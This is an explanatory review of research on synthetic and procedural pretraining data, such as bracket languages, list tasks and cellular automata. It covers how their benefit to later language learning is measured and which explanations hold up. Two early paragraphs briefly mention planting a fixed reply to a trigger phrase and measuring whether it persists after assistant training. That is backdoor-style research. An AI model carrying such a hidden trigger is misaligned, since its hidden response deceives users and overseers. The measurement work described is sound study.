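# Synthetic data in pretraining: how programmatically generated behaviours shape what a model learns later

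## Training stages, kinds of generated data, and how transfer is measured

Synthetic pretraining data is text that a program or another model generates for pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. Some of it reads like ordinary prose, but some has no meaning, such as strings of brackets, lists of numbers with the duplicates removed, or successive states of a grid of cells. Several research groups report that models trained on these meaningless strings before any natural language then learn language faster. Others find that the advantage disappears under a fairer comparison.

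Researchers in this area ask whether abstract generated data helps a model learn from natural text later on, and whether a narrow behaviour they plant early with generated data, such as a fixed reply to a certain phrase, lasts through the training that turns the model into an assistant. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. A model trained on generated bracket sequences may forget how to close brackets and still learn better from natural text, so the first question requires measuring that later learning. The second requires checking whether the model still gives the planted reply after assistant training.

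### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. Any sequence of tokens provides next tokens to predict, even if it has no meaning, so a model can be trained on abstract data such as rows of brackets.

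Developers do this in stages, and the main ones are pretraining and post-training. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lays out the order for a model of 550 billion parameters. Pretraining covers 20 trillion tokens: 15 trillion that Nvidia chose for breadth, then 5 trillion that it chose for quality. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, climbs to its peak over the first 200 billion tokens and falls to a hundredth of that peak over the last 5 trillion. A further phase at the low rate gets the model used to very long inputs. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates curated examples. Reinforcement learning follows, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and finally a step in which specialised teacher models give token-by-token guidance on the model's own outputs. (Many developers also use preference optimisation,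 which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer.)

Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected data between the bulk of pretraining and post-training, though its boundaries are not fixed. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) use the word for a gradual change in the data mix over three phases of pretraining itself, away from general web pages and towards code, mathematics and science. Nvidia makes a similar change and calls it phase 2 of pretraining. Nvidia also mixes examples in the style of fine-tuning data into pretraining, which blurs the line between pretraining and post-training.

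Pre-pretraining comes before all of this, and so far it is mostly a research procedure. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, define it in two steps:

1. Train for $t_0$ steps on a pre-pretraining dataset.
2. Carry the resulting weights over and train for $t_1$ steps on the pretraining dataset.

The aim is to reach the lowest possible loss on the pretraining dataset, and performance on the generated data does not matter in itself. The stage that uses generated data is usually short. In their standard comparison, Hu and colleagues trained for 500 steps on generated data and 10,000 steps on natural text.

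Sometimes only part of the model is carried from one training stage to the next. Bracket strings may need a few hundred tokens and English needs tens of thousands, with no correspondence between the two vocabularies. In most of their runs on abstract data in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) therefore discard two parts of the model between stages: the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, and the output layer, which turns vectors back into token probabilities. They also restart the learning-rate schedule and clear the optimiser's record of earlier adjustments. Only the body of the network is kept in these runs, so any benefit from the earlier stage must come from that part.

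### Procedural data and model-written documents

"Synthetic data" covers both procedural data, which is the output of an explicit algorithm such as a sorting routine or a formal grammar, and model-written documents, which a trained language model composes. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Procedural Pretraining*, but they use "synthetic" only for the output of trained models.

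A document written by a language model can pass on that model's facts, style and opinions, but procedural data, as Jiang and colleagues point out, contains only what a few lines of code can express. If training on procedural data improves a model's English, the improvement cannot come from facts about the world.

Three generators give the flavour.

**k-Shuffle Dyck.** This is a language of $k$ bracket types in which every bracket eventually closes but pairs of different types may cross. With three types, one valid string is

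`( [ { ] ) }`

In the stricter language k-Dyck, the pairs must nest, as in `( [ { } ] )`. Stern and colleagues generate the version in which pairs may cross, with 128 bracket types, which gives 256 tokens. At each position, the program opens a new bracket with probability 0.5 and otherwise closes one of the types currently open. It always closes a bracket when 16 are open and always opens one when none are. The next token is therefore largely random, but a model can predict it better than chance by tracking which brackets are still open.

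**Set.** The program writes a random list, then a separator, then the same list without duplicates, in order of first appearance:

`4 1 4 2 1 | 4 1 2`

Jiang and colleagues count the model's errors only after the separator, since the list before it is random and nobody could predict it.

**A cellular automaton.** This is a row or grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under one rule. In the automaton known as Rule 110 each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. The cell becomes 0 if the three read 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise. Starting from a single 1, the row develops like this:

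`00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010`

Jiang and colleagues show the model one state and ask for the next. A neural cellular automaton is a larger variant that uses a randomly initialised neural network as its rule. Because that network is untrained, its output still counts as procedural. Stern and colleagues run it on a 12 × 12 grid of cells in ten colours, cut each grid into 2 × 2 patches, and give each patch one token. Each grid becomes 36 tokens plus a start and an end marker, and successive grids are joined into a single sequence. They draw a new rule for every sequence, so the model has to work out the rule from the grids it has already seen. They also discard any rule whose output a standard file compressor can shrink to half its size or less, because such patterns are too simple.

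The same procedural data can be encoded for a model in different ways, so token counts are not directly comparable across papers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) write brackets, lists and automata as space-separated integers and pass them through the ordinary tokenizer of SmolLM3, a language model. Each automaton document holds 1,406 integers but takes up about 4,086 tokens on average.

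### What laboratories use now

Large developers already rely heavily on synthetic data in pretraining. Most of what they describe is written by language models, usually by rephrasing existing web pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia applied five rephrasing prompts to pages of fairly high quality and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text and about 800 billion of code. Developers also reuse each other's synthetic data. The model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) was trained on web data taken mostly from Nvidia's open releases, with several passes over the synthetic portions. The 10.6-trillion-token corpus in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes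 synthetic code reviews, rewrites and question-answer pairs. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic corpus, grown from 50,000 Wikipedia articles and intended to cover all of training in a single stage.

Some datasets combine procedural generation with rewording by a language model. For one of Nvidia's legal datasets, a program fills templates with random names, US states and causes of action, and a language model then rewords some of the questions. This data is procedurally generated, but it is in natural language and so still very different from strings of brackets. Evidence that rephrased web pages help a model doesn't show that abstract sequences do.

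### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

To say that one model has learned language better than another, researchers mostly compare how well each predicts natural text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th actual token of a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i .$$

The loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

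Perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Both figures depend on how the tokenizer cuts up the text. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is not comparable with another's. Bits per byte removes most of this problem by spreading the loss over the bytes of the underlying text:

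$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2},$$

where $b$ is the average number of bytes per token. Sirovatka and colleagues measured $b$ at 4.84 for their own tokenizer on English web text and 4.64 for that of the Qwen 3 models. A loss of 3.00 nats per token comes to 0.894 bits per byte with the Trinity tokenizer and 0.933 with Qwen's. On loss per token the two models would seem equal, when in fact one predicts the text better.

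Suppose a change in training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.98 nats. Perplexity falls from 20.09 to 19.69, or about 2%. A drop of 0.02 nats lowers perplexity by about 2% from any starting loss, because it multiplies perplexity by $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.980$. The loss itself falls by only 0.02/3.00, or 0.7%, and bits per byte also falls by 0.7%. The same improvement therefore looks about three times as large when reported as perplexity.

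The result of one training run, the largest experiment by Hu and colleagues, has been reported in three ways. Stern and colleagues restate it as a reduction of about 0.6% in loss, or about 2% in perplexity. Hu and colleagues themselves emphasize that the model needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. The last figure is much larger because loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a small further reduction takes many tokens.

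### What to compare with what

The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of unit. Suppose ordinary pretraining uses 100 units of compute, all on natural text, and a researcher wants to test 5 units of bracket strings.

| Run | Brackets | Natural text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Additive | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Natural-text control | 0 | 5 + 100 | 105 |
| Compute-matched | 5 | 95 | 100 |

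An additive comparison adds generated data, such as bracket sequences, to a fixed amount of natural text. Jiang and colleagues use this design to ask whether procedural data supplies something that natural text alone does not. A compute-matched comparison fixes the total budget instead, so generated data replaces some of the natural text. Stern and colleagues use a fraction $\alpha$ of a total budget $C$ for generated data and the remaining $(1-\alpha)C$ for natural text, which tests whether the generated data helps more than the text it replaces. A method can pass the first test and fail the second. If 5 units of bracket sequences help as much as 2 units of natural text, adding them improves the model, but replacing 5 units of text with them makes it worse.

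Even when text is scarce, the additive comparison is a poor guide to how to use compute, because a developer who has run out of new text can still use spare compute to train on the old text again. Stern and colleagues compare generated data with this alternative when they restrict natural text to 100 million tokens. In most of these runs they budget by arithmetic operations instead of tokens, because a small bracket vocabulary reduces the computation needed to process each token.

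The natural-text control is needed because the additive run in the table has had 105 units of training and the baseline only 100. If the additive run does better, the extra training alone may explain it. The control replaces the brackets with an equal amount of fresh natural text. Brackets are more useful per unit than natural text only if the additive run outperforms this control. Hu and colleagues add runs that begin with random strings to test whether any warm-up would be enough. Jiang and colleagues shuffle their procedural sequences for a similar reason, keeping the tokens but destroying their order.

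A weakened control can make brackets look better than they are. In Hu and colleagues' control, the learning rate warms up twice, once for each stage, as it does in the bracket runs. But a model that stays on natural text throughout doesn't need a restart, and Stern and colleagues found that clearing the optimiser state at the boundary between stages made their natural-text control worse. They keep that control on one uninterrupted schedule.

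Loss also averages over everything in a text, so researchers add narrower tests. BLiMP uses pairs of sentences that differ only in grammaticality, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", and measures how often the model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one. Verbatim retrieval measures how well the model predicts the second occurrence of a list of words that appears twice in a passage. Retention measures how well the model still predicts the brackets after training on English.

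Planted behaviours need a different measure, persistence, which is how often the model still gives the planted response after later training. This also requires a control model that went through the same later training without the planted data, because an assistant may give the response for other reasons.

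## The view that formal languages prepare a model for grammar

Bracket strings share no words with English and contain no facts, so researchers who find that brackets help a model learn English mostly credit the brackets' structure. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet", so a reader has to connect words that are not next to each other. On this view, a model trained on brackets has already learned some of how to make such connections, so it needs less English to work out the grammar. Researchers call this kind of head start an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

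The idea comes as much from linguistics as from engineering. According to one prominent theory, recursion, which puts phrases inside phrases of the same type, makes human language learnable. Researchers can give a neural network a different bias by choosing what it trains on first and then observe the effect, which they cannot do with a child. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses 2,000 initial steps of training on shuffled brackets to give a model a weak bias towards hierarchy.

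### Music, code and brackets

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, on one source each. They then froze the recurrent weights and fitted only the word embeddings to Spanish. Embeddings don't determine how one word connects to the next, so any ability to connect Spanish words had to come from the first source.

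| First training source | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words at Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of numbers | 171 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |

All of these are poor scores for Spanish, as one would expect from a network whose core never trained on it, but the differences are large. The music used just 310 symbols and had nothing in common with Spanish on the surface. (*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) returns to music and gives a similar explanation, that attention weights carry long-range and hierarchical structure over to language.)

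The nested pairs were meant to isolate recursion. A number opens a pair, the same number closes it, and the most recently opened pair always closes first. As a control, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky built a version in which pairs can cross, with the distances within pairs taken from the links between words in Spanish sentences. This version worked as well as the nested one, so pairing produced the benefit even without recursion.

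Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, objected to using the same symbol to open and close a pair, because linked words in a sentence are usually different, like "I" and "am". They gave each pair distinct opening and closing symbols, trained small LSTMs and transformers on 12.8 million artificial sentences, and then fitted new embeddings to English with the rest of the network frozen. With this change, nested pairs gave lower perplexity than crossing ones. Nesting also helped with parsing, the task of working out which word depends on which.

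Other results in the same study weaken the grammatical interpretation. Pretraining on English, Spanish or Japanese beat every artificial language. An artificial language with no pairs, in which the words of a sentence tended to share a topic, also helped. Ri and Tsuruoka found that training on nested structures had led each token's internal vector to store information about its neighbours. They concluded that part of what transfers is a tendency to use context and position, which is much less than a grammar.

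The third study, *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023), trained a transformer of GPT-2's smallest size on one artificial language at a time, then fine-tuned all its weights on English, Japanese or Basque Wikipedia. Each artificial language had 500 symbols and a billion tokens. In all three human languages, crossing brackets gave the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, random ten-symbol blocks that each appeared twice, and random symbols. The distance between opening and closing brackets followed the same distribution in the crossing and nested languages, so longer links can't explain the difference between them. Making just 1% of the brackets in the nested language cross lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and making 10% cross lowered it by 9. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky connect this to a common view in linguistics that human syntax is mostly nested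 with a few crossing links, such as those between nouns and verbs in Swiss German.

Crossing brackets therefore worked as well as nested ones in the 2020 study, worse in the 2022 study and better in the 2023 study. Ri and Tsuruoka could trace their 2022 result to the distinct closing symbols, but crossing brackets did better in 2023 even though those languages also had distinct closing symbols. The studies also differ in network size, how they placed the crossing pairs and whether they froze the weights, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

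### The expressivity hypothesis

Hu and colleagues proposed a reason why crossing brackets might work better. It combines two ways of ranking languages by difficulty.

The older ranking, the Chomsky hierarchy, sorts languages by the kind of grammar needed to produce them. Nested brackets form a context-free language. Crossing brackets belong to a more complex class, the context-sensitive languages, as do a few constructions in human languages. Regular languages, which are simpler than both, can't capture the hierarchy of phrases in a sentence.

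The newer ranking is based on what a transformer can compute. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. A transformer can carry out any C-RASP program, and earlier work had linked C-RASP to the patterns that transformers still get right on strings longer than those in training. A C-RASP program can count how many round brackets have opened so far, but it can't compare two particular positions.

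Counting is all that k-Shuffle Dyck requires. Let $o_\kappa(i)$ and $c_\kappa(i)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets of type $\kappa$ among the first $i$ tokens. A string of $n$ tokens is valid if, for every type $\kappa$,

$$o_\kappa(n) = c_\kappa(n) \quad \text{and} \quad c_\kappa(i) \le o_\kappa(i) \ \text{ for all } i \le n .$$

Checking an ordinary k-Dyck string takes more memory than checking one whose brackets may cross. Suppose a string starts with $m$ opening brackets of various types. In k-Dyck, the rest must close them in exactly the reverse order, so checking it requires remembering the order of all $m$, which takes information proportional to $m$. If brackets may cross, only the number of each type matters, and storing those numbers takes information proportional to $\log m$. Crossing brackets are therefore easier for a transformer than nested ones, although Chomsky's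 hierarchy ranks them as harder.

Hu and colleagues' expressivity hypothesis is that a helpful language should have hierarchical structure and should also be definable in C-RASP. They chose four languages to test it:

| | Context-free | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Definable in C-RASP** | 1-Dyck: `( ( ( ) ) )` | k-Shuffle Dyck: `( [ { ] ) }` |
| **Not definable in C-RASP** | k-Dyck: `( [ { } ] )` | copying: `1 2 3 1 2 3` |

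Copying has many crossing links but no hierarchy. The hypothesis favours the two languages in the top row.

### Predicting a closing bracket

The string `( [ ( ] ) )` belongs to a language with round, square and curly brackets. Under the definition in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), it interleaves two simpler strings, `( ( ) )` and `[ ]`, each of which keeps its own order.

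After the first three tokens, `( [ (`, two round brackets and one square bracket are open. The generating program opens another bracket half the time and otherwise closes one of the open types at random, so the best possible prediction gives `)` and `]` a probability of 1/4 each and `}` a probability of zero. In the nested language, `)` would be the only legal closing bracket, because a closing bracket there must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026).

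The fourth token is `]`. The only brackets still open are two round ones, so `)` now has probability 1/2. This probability doesn't depend on which of the two the next `)` will close.

An attention head can do this counting. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of values that it reads from the tokens so far. Suppose that it weights them all equally and reads +1 from every `(`, −1 from every `)` and 0 from anything else. Its output after $i$ tokens is

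$$\frac{o(i) - c(i)}{i},$$

which is 2/3 after `( [ (`, 2/4 after the `]`, 1/5 after the first `)` and 0 at the end. A positive value means that a round bracket is open. Later parts of the network can turn this into a probability for `)`, and the other types work the same way. This is one arrangement that would do the job; Hu and colleagues did not trace whether their trained heads work like this.

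Keeping count of open brackets greatly improves a model's predictions. If four of 64 bracket types are open and the total probability of a closing bracket is 1/2, a model that keeps count can give each of the four possible closing brackets a probability of 1/8, while a model that doesn't must spread the 1/2 over all 64 types, at 1/128 each.

### What the brackets changed

In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family on about 665 million tokens of C4, a corpus of web pages. They tried four lengths of pre-pretraining for each formal language and reported the best. The last column gives the number of steps on web text that each step of pre-pretraining replaced.

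| Pre-pretraining data | Loss on web text | BLiMP | Loss on repeated lists | Steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 | 7.15 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 | 3.57 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 | 3.01 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 | −0.25 |
| More web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 | 6.65 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 | −5.97 |
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 | n/a |

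Pre-pretraining on random integers left the model worse off than no pre-pretraining, so the gain doesn't come from just any warm-up. Pre-pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck lowered loss on 99.8% of validation documents. Simple token statistics don't explain the gain either. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of the bracket data that matched its frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but did not follow the bracket rule. All of the imitations did worse than the bracket data, though closer imitations did better than looser ones.

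The evidence for the C-RASP half of the hypothesis is weaker. k-Dyck, which C-RASP can't define, did only 0.002 nats worse than k-Shuffle Dyck, and the reported spread on each figure is about 0.015. k-Dyck also beat 1-Dyck, which meets both conditions. The two languages differed more clearly in how much pre-pretraining they needed, since k-Shuffle Dyck did best with 500 steps and k-Dyck with about 1,000. For every language that helped, too much pre-pretraining reduced the benefit to learning English later.

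The evidence on grammar is mixed too. BLiMP accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, and copying raised it slightly despite increasing the loss. k-Shuffle Dyck helped most with words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, raising accuracy from 51.7% to 58.3%. But accuracy fell from 70.5% to 68.9% on sentences in which a word like "what" must be linked to a later gap, although a bracket-like bias ought to help most with those. The improvement on repeated lists was clearer, at 0.096 nats against 0.039 on web text, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* later found that the gains track retrieval, not grammar.

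Hu and colleagues then ran the experiment on a one-billion-parameter model. Without brackets, the model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of C4. With 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, which is the 33% saving ($1 - 1.10/1.63$). That figure comes from a single run and from early in training, at fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas a common recommendation is at least 20.

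### Attention heads that serve both brackets and English

If bracket training builds machinery for syntax, the model should still use that machinery after it has learned English. To test this, Hu and colleagues took a model just trained on k-Shuffle Dyck and removed half of its attention heads while keeping bracket prediction as good as possible. They then restored the removed heads and trained the complete model on English. Finally, they switched off the restored heads by fixing each one's output at its average.

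With only the bracket heads working, the model predicted English and judged grammaticality better than with only the other half of its heads or a random half, but not as well as the complete model. Removing the other half also reduced accuracy more on word forms than on syntax and meaning, as one would expect if the bracket heads mainly handle structure.

The attention heads that the models used for brackets were also important for English, but the test doesn't show whether they do the same job in both. It covered only models trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck, and heads that form early might stay important whatever the training data. Bracket training also improved accuracy on word forms, though much of that ability depends on other heads, so the reuse of syntactic heads can't be the whole explanation.

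### Adding markers to the brackets

In k-Shuffle Dyck, a closing bracket may have several possible partners. This ambiguity doesn't affect next-token prediction, which only requires counting the open brackets of each type, but in natural language it matters which words belong together. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) designed data that removes this ambiguity. The title refers to Noam Chomsky's proposal that children are born with constraints that guide them towards human-like grammars.

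The MP-Struct generator builds the skeleton of a sentence in steps taken from Chomsky's later theory. It joins elements into phrases, makes the subject and verb agree in number, and moves some phrases to the front, leaving a trace where they were. It then outputs the brackets and labels without the words. A more abstract version, MP-Struct Core, keeps a fixed order of layers and puts a marker token next to the brackets in each layer, so that each closing bracket clearly matches one opening bracket.

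For each kind of data, Mita and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for 500 steps on that data and then for 25,000 steps on C4. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Pre-pretraining data | Saving in training steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 75.8% |
| Random tokens | none | 76.1% |
| 1-Dyck | none | 75.9% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 29% | 76.4% |
| MP-Struct | 29% | 75.5% |
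| MP-Struct Core | 31% | 76.4% |

This supports Hu and colleagues' result at a billion parameters, with three seeds instead of one, but it fits their hypothesis less well. 1-Dyck meets both conditions and brought no saving, while MP-Struct Core isn't definable in C-RASP and saved at least as much as k-Shuffle Dyck. However, Hu and colleagues had presented C-RASP as a tendency, not a strict requirement. It is still unclear whether markers are better than plain brackets, because the gap of two percentage points is well within the variation between seeds, which is about six points. The markers also enlarge the vocabulary, as Mita and colleagues acknowledge, and that could have its own effect.

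MP-Struct brought the same saving as k-Shuffle Dyck but did not improve BLiMP scores, so a model can learn faster without getting better at grammar. Mita and colleagues also trained models on English with the token order reversed. After k-Shuffle Dyck, a model learned reversed English about as easily as ordinary English, but after MP-Struct it learned the reversed text less easily. The k-Shuffle Dyck result makes sense because a shuffled bracket string read backwards, with opening and closing brackets swapped, is another valid string, so the training data does not favour either direction. Whatever k-Shuffle Dyck teaches is not specific to human language. Jiang and colleagues also report gains from simple algorithms, which have even less to do with grammar.

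### Replication in six languages

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated Hu and colleagues' procedure in many more settings, covering English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish, three model sizes, and the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tokenizers. For each combination they tried k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck with 64 and 128 bracket types, and they ran everything with three seeds.

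The English result also held for the smallest model, which has 154 million parameters outside the embeddings. Seven of the eight combinations of tokenizer and bracket language saved tokens with every seed. Results for the other languages were less reliable. Across all six languages, 15 of 24 combinations with the Llama tokenizer gave a gain with every seed, but only 5 of 24 did with the Gemma tokenizer. One possible reason for the difference is that each bracket is written as a number, which the Gemma tokenizer splits into digits, so a single bracket can become three tokens.

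k-Dyck with 128 types was the only bracket language that helped with every seed in all six languages, and it did so only in the smallest model with the Llama tokenizer. k-Shuffle Dyck with 128 types, the best setting in Hu and colleagues' experiments, gave a consistent gain only in English. The C-RASP condition doesn't predict this result either.

Results for larger models varied widely between seeds, even in English. With 481 million parameters outside the embeddings, the Gemma tokenizer and k-Shuffle Dyck with 128 types, one seed reached the baseline's final loss with 16% fewer tokens. The other two never reached it, and the baseline was ahead by 22% and 19% on the same measure. Measuring in tokens magnifies the differences between seeds but can't turn a gain into a loss. A saving from a single run, such as the 33%, is therefore weak evidence.

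Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested the grammatical explanation directly. If k-Shuffle Dyck teaches a model to handle crossing links, it should help most in languages where such links are common. They found no stable correlation between the gains and the share of crossing links, and almost none with the more than 20 other linguistic properties they checked. But the study covered only six European languages, which is too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the models were trained on fewer than three tokens of text per parameter.

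## The view that simple algorithms teach reusable operations

Gains from training on bracket data don't closely track the data's grammar, so some researchers prefer the simpler explanation that predicting brackets teaches operations needed for almost any text, such as finding an earlier token or keeping track of what is still open. If so, training on the output of a program that copies or sorts random symbols should help too.

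The Set task, which removes duplicates from a list, shows what such an operation involves. Suppose a model has to continue this sequence:

`4 1 4 2 1 | 4 1`

One way is to find how far through the list the answer has got, move to the next token, which is 4, see that 4 already appears after the separator, skip it and write 2. Although predicting English text rarely involves deduplicating a list, it often involves looking something up earlier in the text, for example when a surname returns three paragraphs after its first mention. On this view, training on the lists teaches parts of the network to do this lookup, and later training on text reuses those parts.

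### LIME and the Set task

An early version of this idea was aimed at mathematical reasoning. In 2021 Wu, Rabe and colleagues published LIME, a set of three tasks named after the kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished: deduction, induction and abduction. Each example has a rule, a list of substitutions and the result of applying them:

- Rule: `A + B = B + A`
- Substitutions: `A → x`, `B → y y`
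- Result: `x + y y = y y + x`

In the deduction task, the model is given the rule and the substitutions and has to write the result. In induction it has to recover the rule, and in abduction it has to recover the substitutions. The real data uses random tokens instead of letters and signs, so a model can learn to substitute but can't learn any mathematics.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, asked whether a task needs to be this elaborate. They trained T5-Small, a 60-million-parameter model that reads one text and writes another, on a million examples of each synthetic task. They then fine-tuned it on six practical tasks: summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java into C#, predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and two tasks that turn questions into formal queries. For comparison, they fine-tuned the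 same model from random weights and from ordinary pretraining on web text. The share of the benefit of natural pretraining that a synthetic task provides is

$$\frac{\text{score after synthetic data} - \text{score from random weights}}{\text{score after natural text} - \text{score from random weights}} .$$

On questions about a passage, the model gave exactly the right answer 17.2% of the time from random weights, 48.3% after Set and 77.5% after natural text. Set therefore provided (48.3 − 17.2)/(77.5 − 17.2), or 52%, of the benefit. Averaged over all six tasks, the shares were:

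| Synthetic task | Share of the benefit of natural pretraining |
|---|---|
| LIME | 67% |
| Set | 65% |
| Nested brackets | 49% |
| Summaries of nonsense documents | 47% |
| Copying | 46% |

Set did almost as well as LIME, though it has none of LIME's logical design. Copying did about as well as the nonsense summaries, which other researchers had built from 21 operations that people use when they summarise.

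These percentages can make small effects look large. Natural pretraining raised accuracy on Java translation only from 57.0% to 61.6%, so Set's 52% of that gain is 2.4 points. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures don't show synthetic pretraining is worth using in practice. Training for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia helped more than 10,000 steps on Set or 30,000 steps on LIME. Natural text was also better preparation for the code and chemistry tasks, although neither is in natural language.

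### Learned operations or better starting weights

Training on Set might help by moving a network's weights to a better typical size, rather than by teaching it any operation. A network starts with random weights, and their typical size affects how well it learns.

To test this, Wu and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of each block of weights in the Set-trained model. They then drew random weights for a new model from distributions with those means and standard deviations. The new model kept nothing the old one had learned about removing duplicates, but it still got 39% of the benefit of natural pretraining, three fifths of what Set provided.

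An even simpler change provided 21%. A layer norm rescales the vectors that enter a part of the network, and T5 normally starts its scaling parameters at 1. In the synthetically trained models, the parameters just before attention had mostly fallen below 0.4. When Wu and colleagues set them all to 0.2 in an otherwise untrained model, the summarisation score rose from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 32.8 after pretraining on Set.

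Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have little to do with reusable operations. But the statistics of the weights did not explain all of it, and the models were small and fine-tuned on limited data. One of the query tasks had only 2,700 training examples, which gives a model little chance to recover from a poor initialization.

### Which programs help with which skills

Jiang and colleagues looked for particular operations by training very small models on one program at a time and then testing them on other tasks. Four of their ten programs are Set, nested brackets, crossing brackets and the automaton Rule 110. Like Set, the other six transform a list, and the model's errors count only in the final part of each sequence:

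- Identity: `1 2 3 | 1 2 3`
- Reverse: `1 2 3 | 3 2 1`
- Sort: `3 1 2 | 1 2 3`
- Delete: `1 2 3 | 2 | 1 3`
- Union: `1 2 | 2 3 | 1 2 3`
- Stack: `1 2 3 P | 2 1`

In Stack, each number goes on top of a pile and P removes the top one. The model has to list what remains, from the top down.

The main test was needle-in-a-haystack recall. The model reads 30 pairs, each a marker followed by a value, then sees one of the markers again and has to produce its value. The other tests were adding five-digit numbers, adding ten-digit numbers written backwards, multiplication, and sorting ten numbers. Writing the digits backwards makes addition easier because the model can carry from one digit to the next as it writes. Most of the models had two layers, and Jiang and colleagues averaged their results over ten seeds, except for multiplication, which used a larger model and three seeds.

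| Test | No procedural data | After the best program | After the worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3% | 98.3% (nested brackets) | 7.3% (crossing brackets) |
| Addition | 59.1% | 87.8% (nested brackets) | 46.1% (Reverse) |
| Reversed addition | 76.4% | 91.1% (Rule 110) | 34.9% (Stack) |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 63.5% (Union) | 37.4% (crossing brackets) |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 98.7% (nested brackets) | 16.7% (Reverse) |

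The jump in recall from 11% to 98% is the strongest evidence in the study that a program can teach a reusable operation. A likely reason is that closing a nested bracket, like recall, requires the model to find one particular earlier token. Crossing brackets require the model only to keep counts, and they barely helped with recall in any version Jiang and colleagues tried.

A model that first learned to reverse lists sorted far less accurately than one with no earlier training, even after the same training on sorting. No program improved all five skills, so the operations these programs teach are specific, and the wrong one can interfere with later learning.

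### What the controls rule out

Wu and colleagues' results on weight statistics suggested a simpler explanation for gains like these. Jiang and colleagues tested that explanation and others with several controls.

A control experiment shuffled the tokens within every sequence generated by the best program for each test. Recall fell back to 10.3%, and none of the other tests showed a clear gain over no procedural training. This rules out extra training and token frequencies as explanations for the gains from the unshuffled sequences.

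They also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Recall fell from 98.9% to 17.2%, and addition from 87.8% to 61.0%, close to the 59.1% of an untrained start. The size of the weights therefore can't explain the gains in recall or addition. Sorting kept most of its gain, falling only from 98.7% to 94.2%, compared with 82.7% from an untrained start. Wu and colleagues' explanation may therefore hold for sorting but not for recall.

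If the exact weights matter, adding random noise to them should gradually remove the benefit. Recall fell from 98.9% to 50.8% with a moderate amount of noise and to 32.9% with twice as much. Scores on reversed addition did not fall steadily. They were 74.0%, 91.0% and 83.6% as the noise increased, but they varied so much between seeds that they are weak evidence either way.

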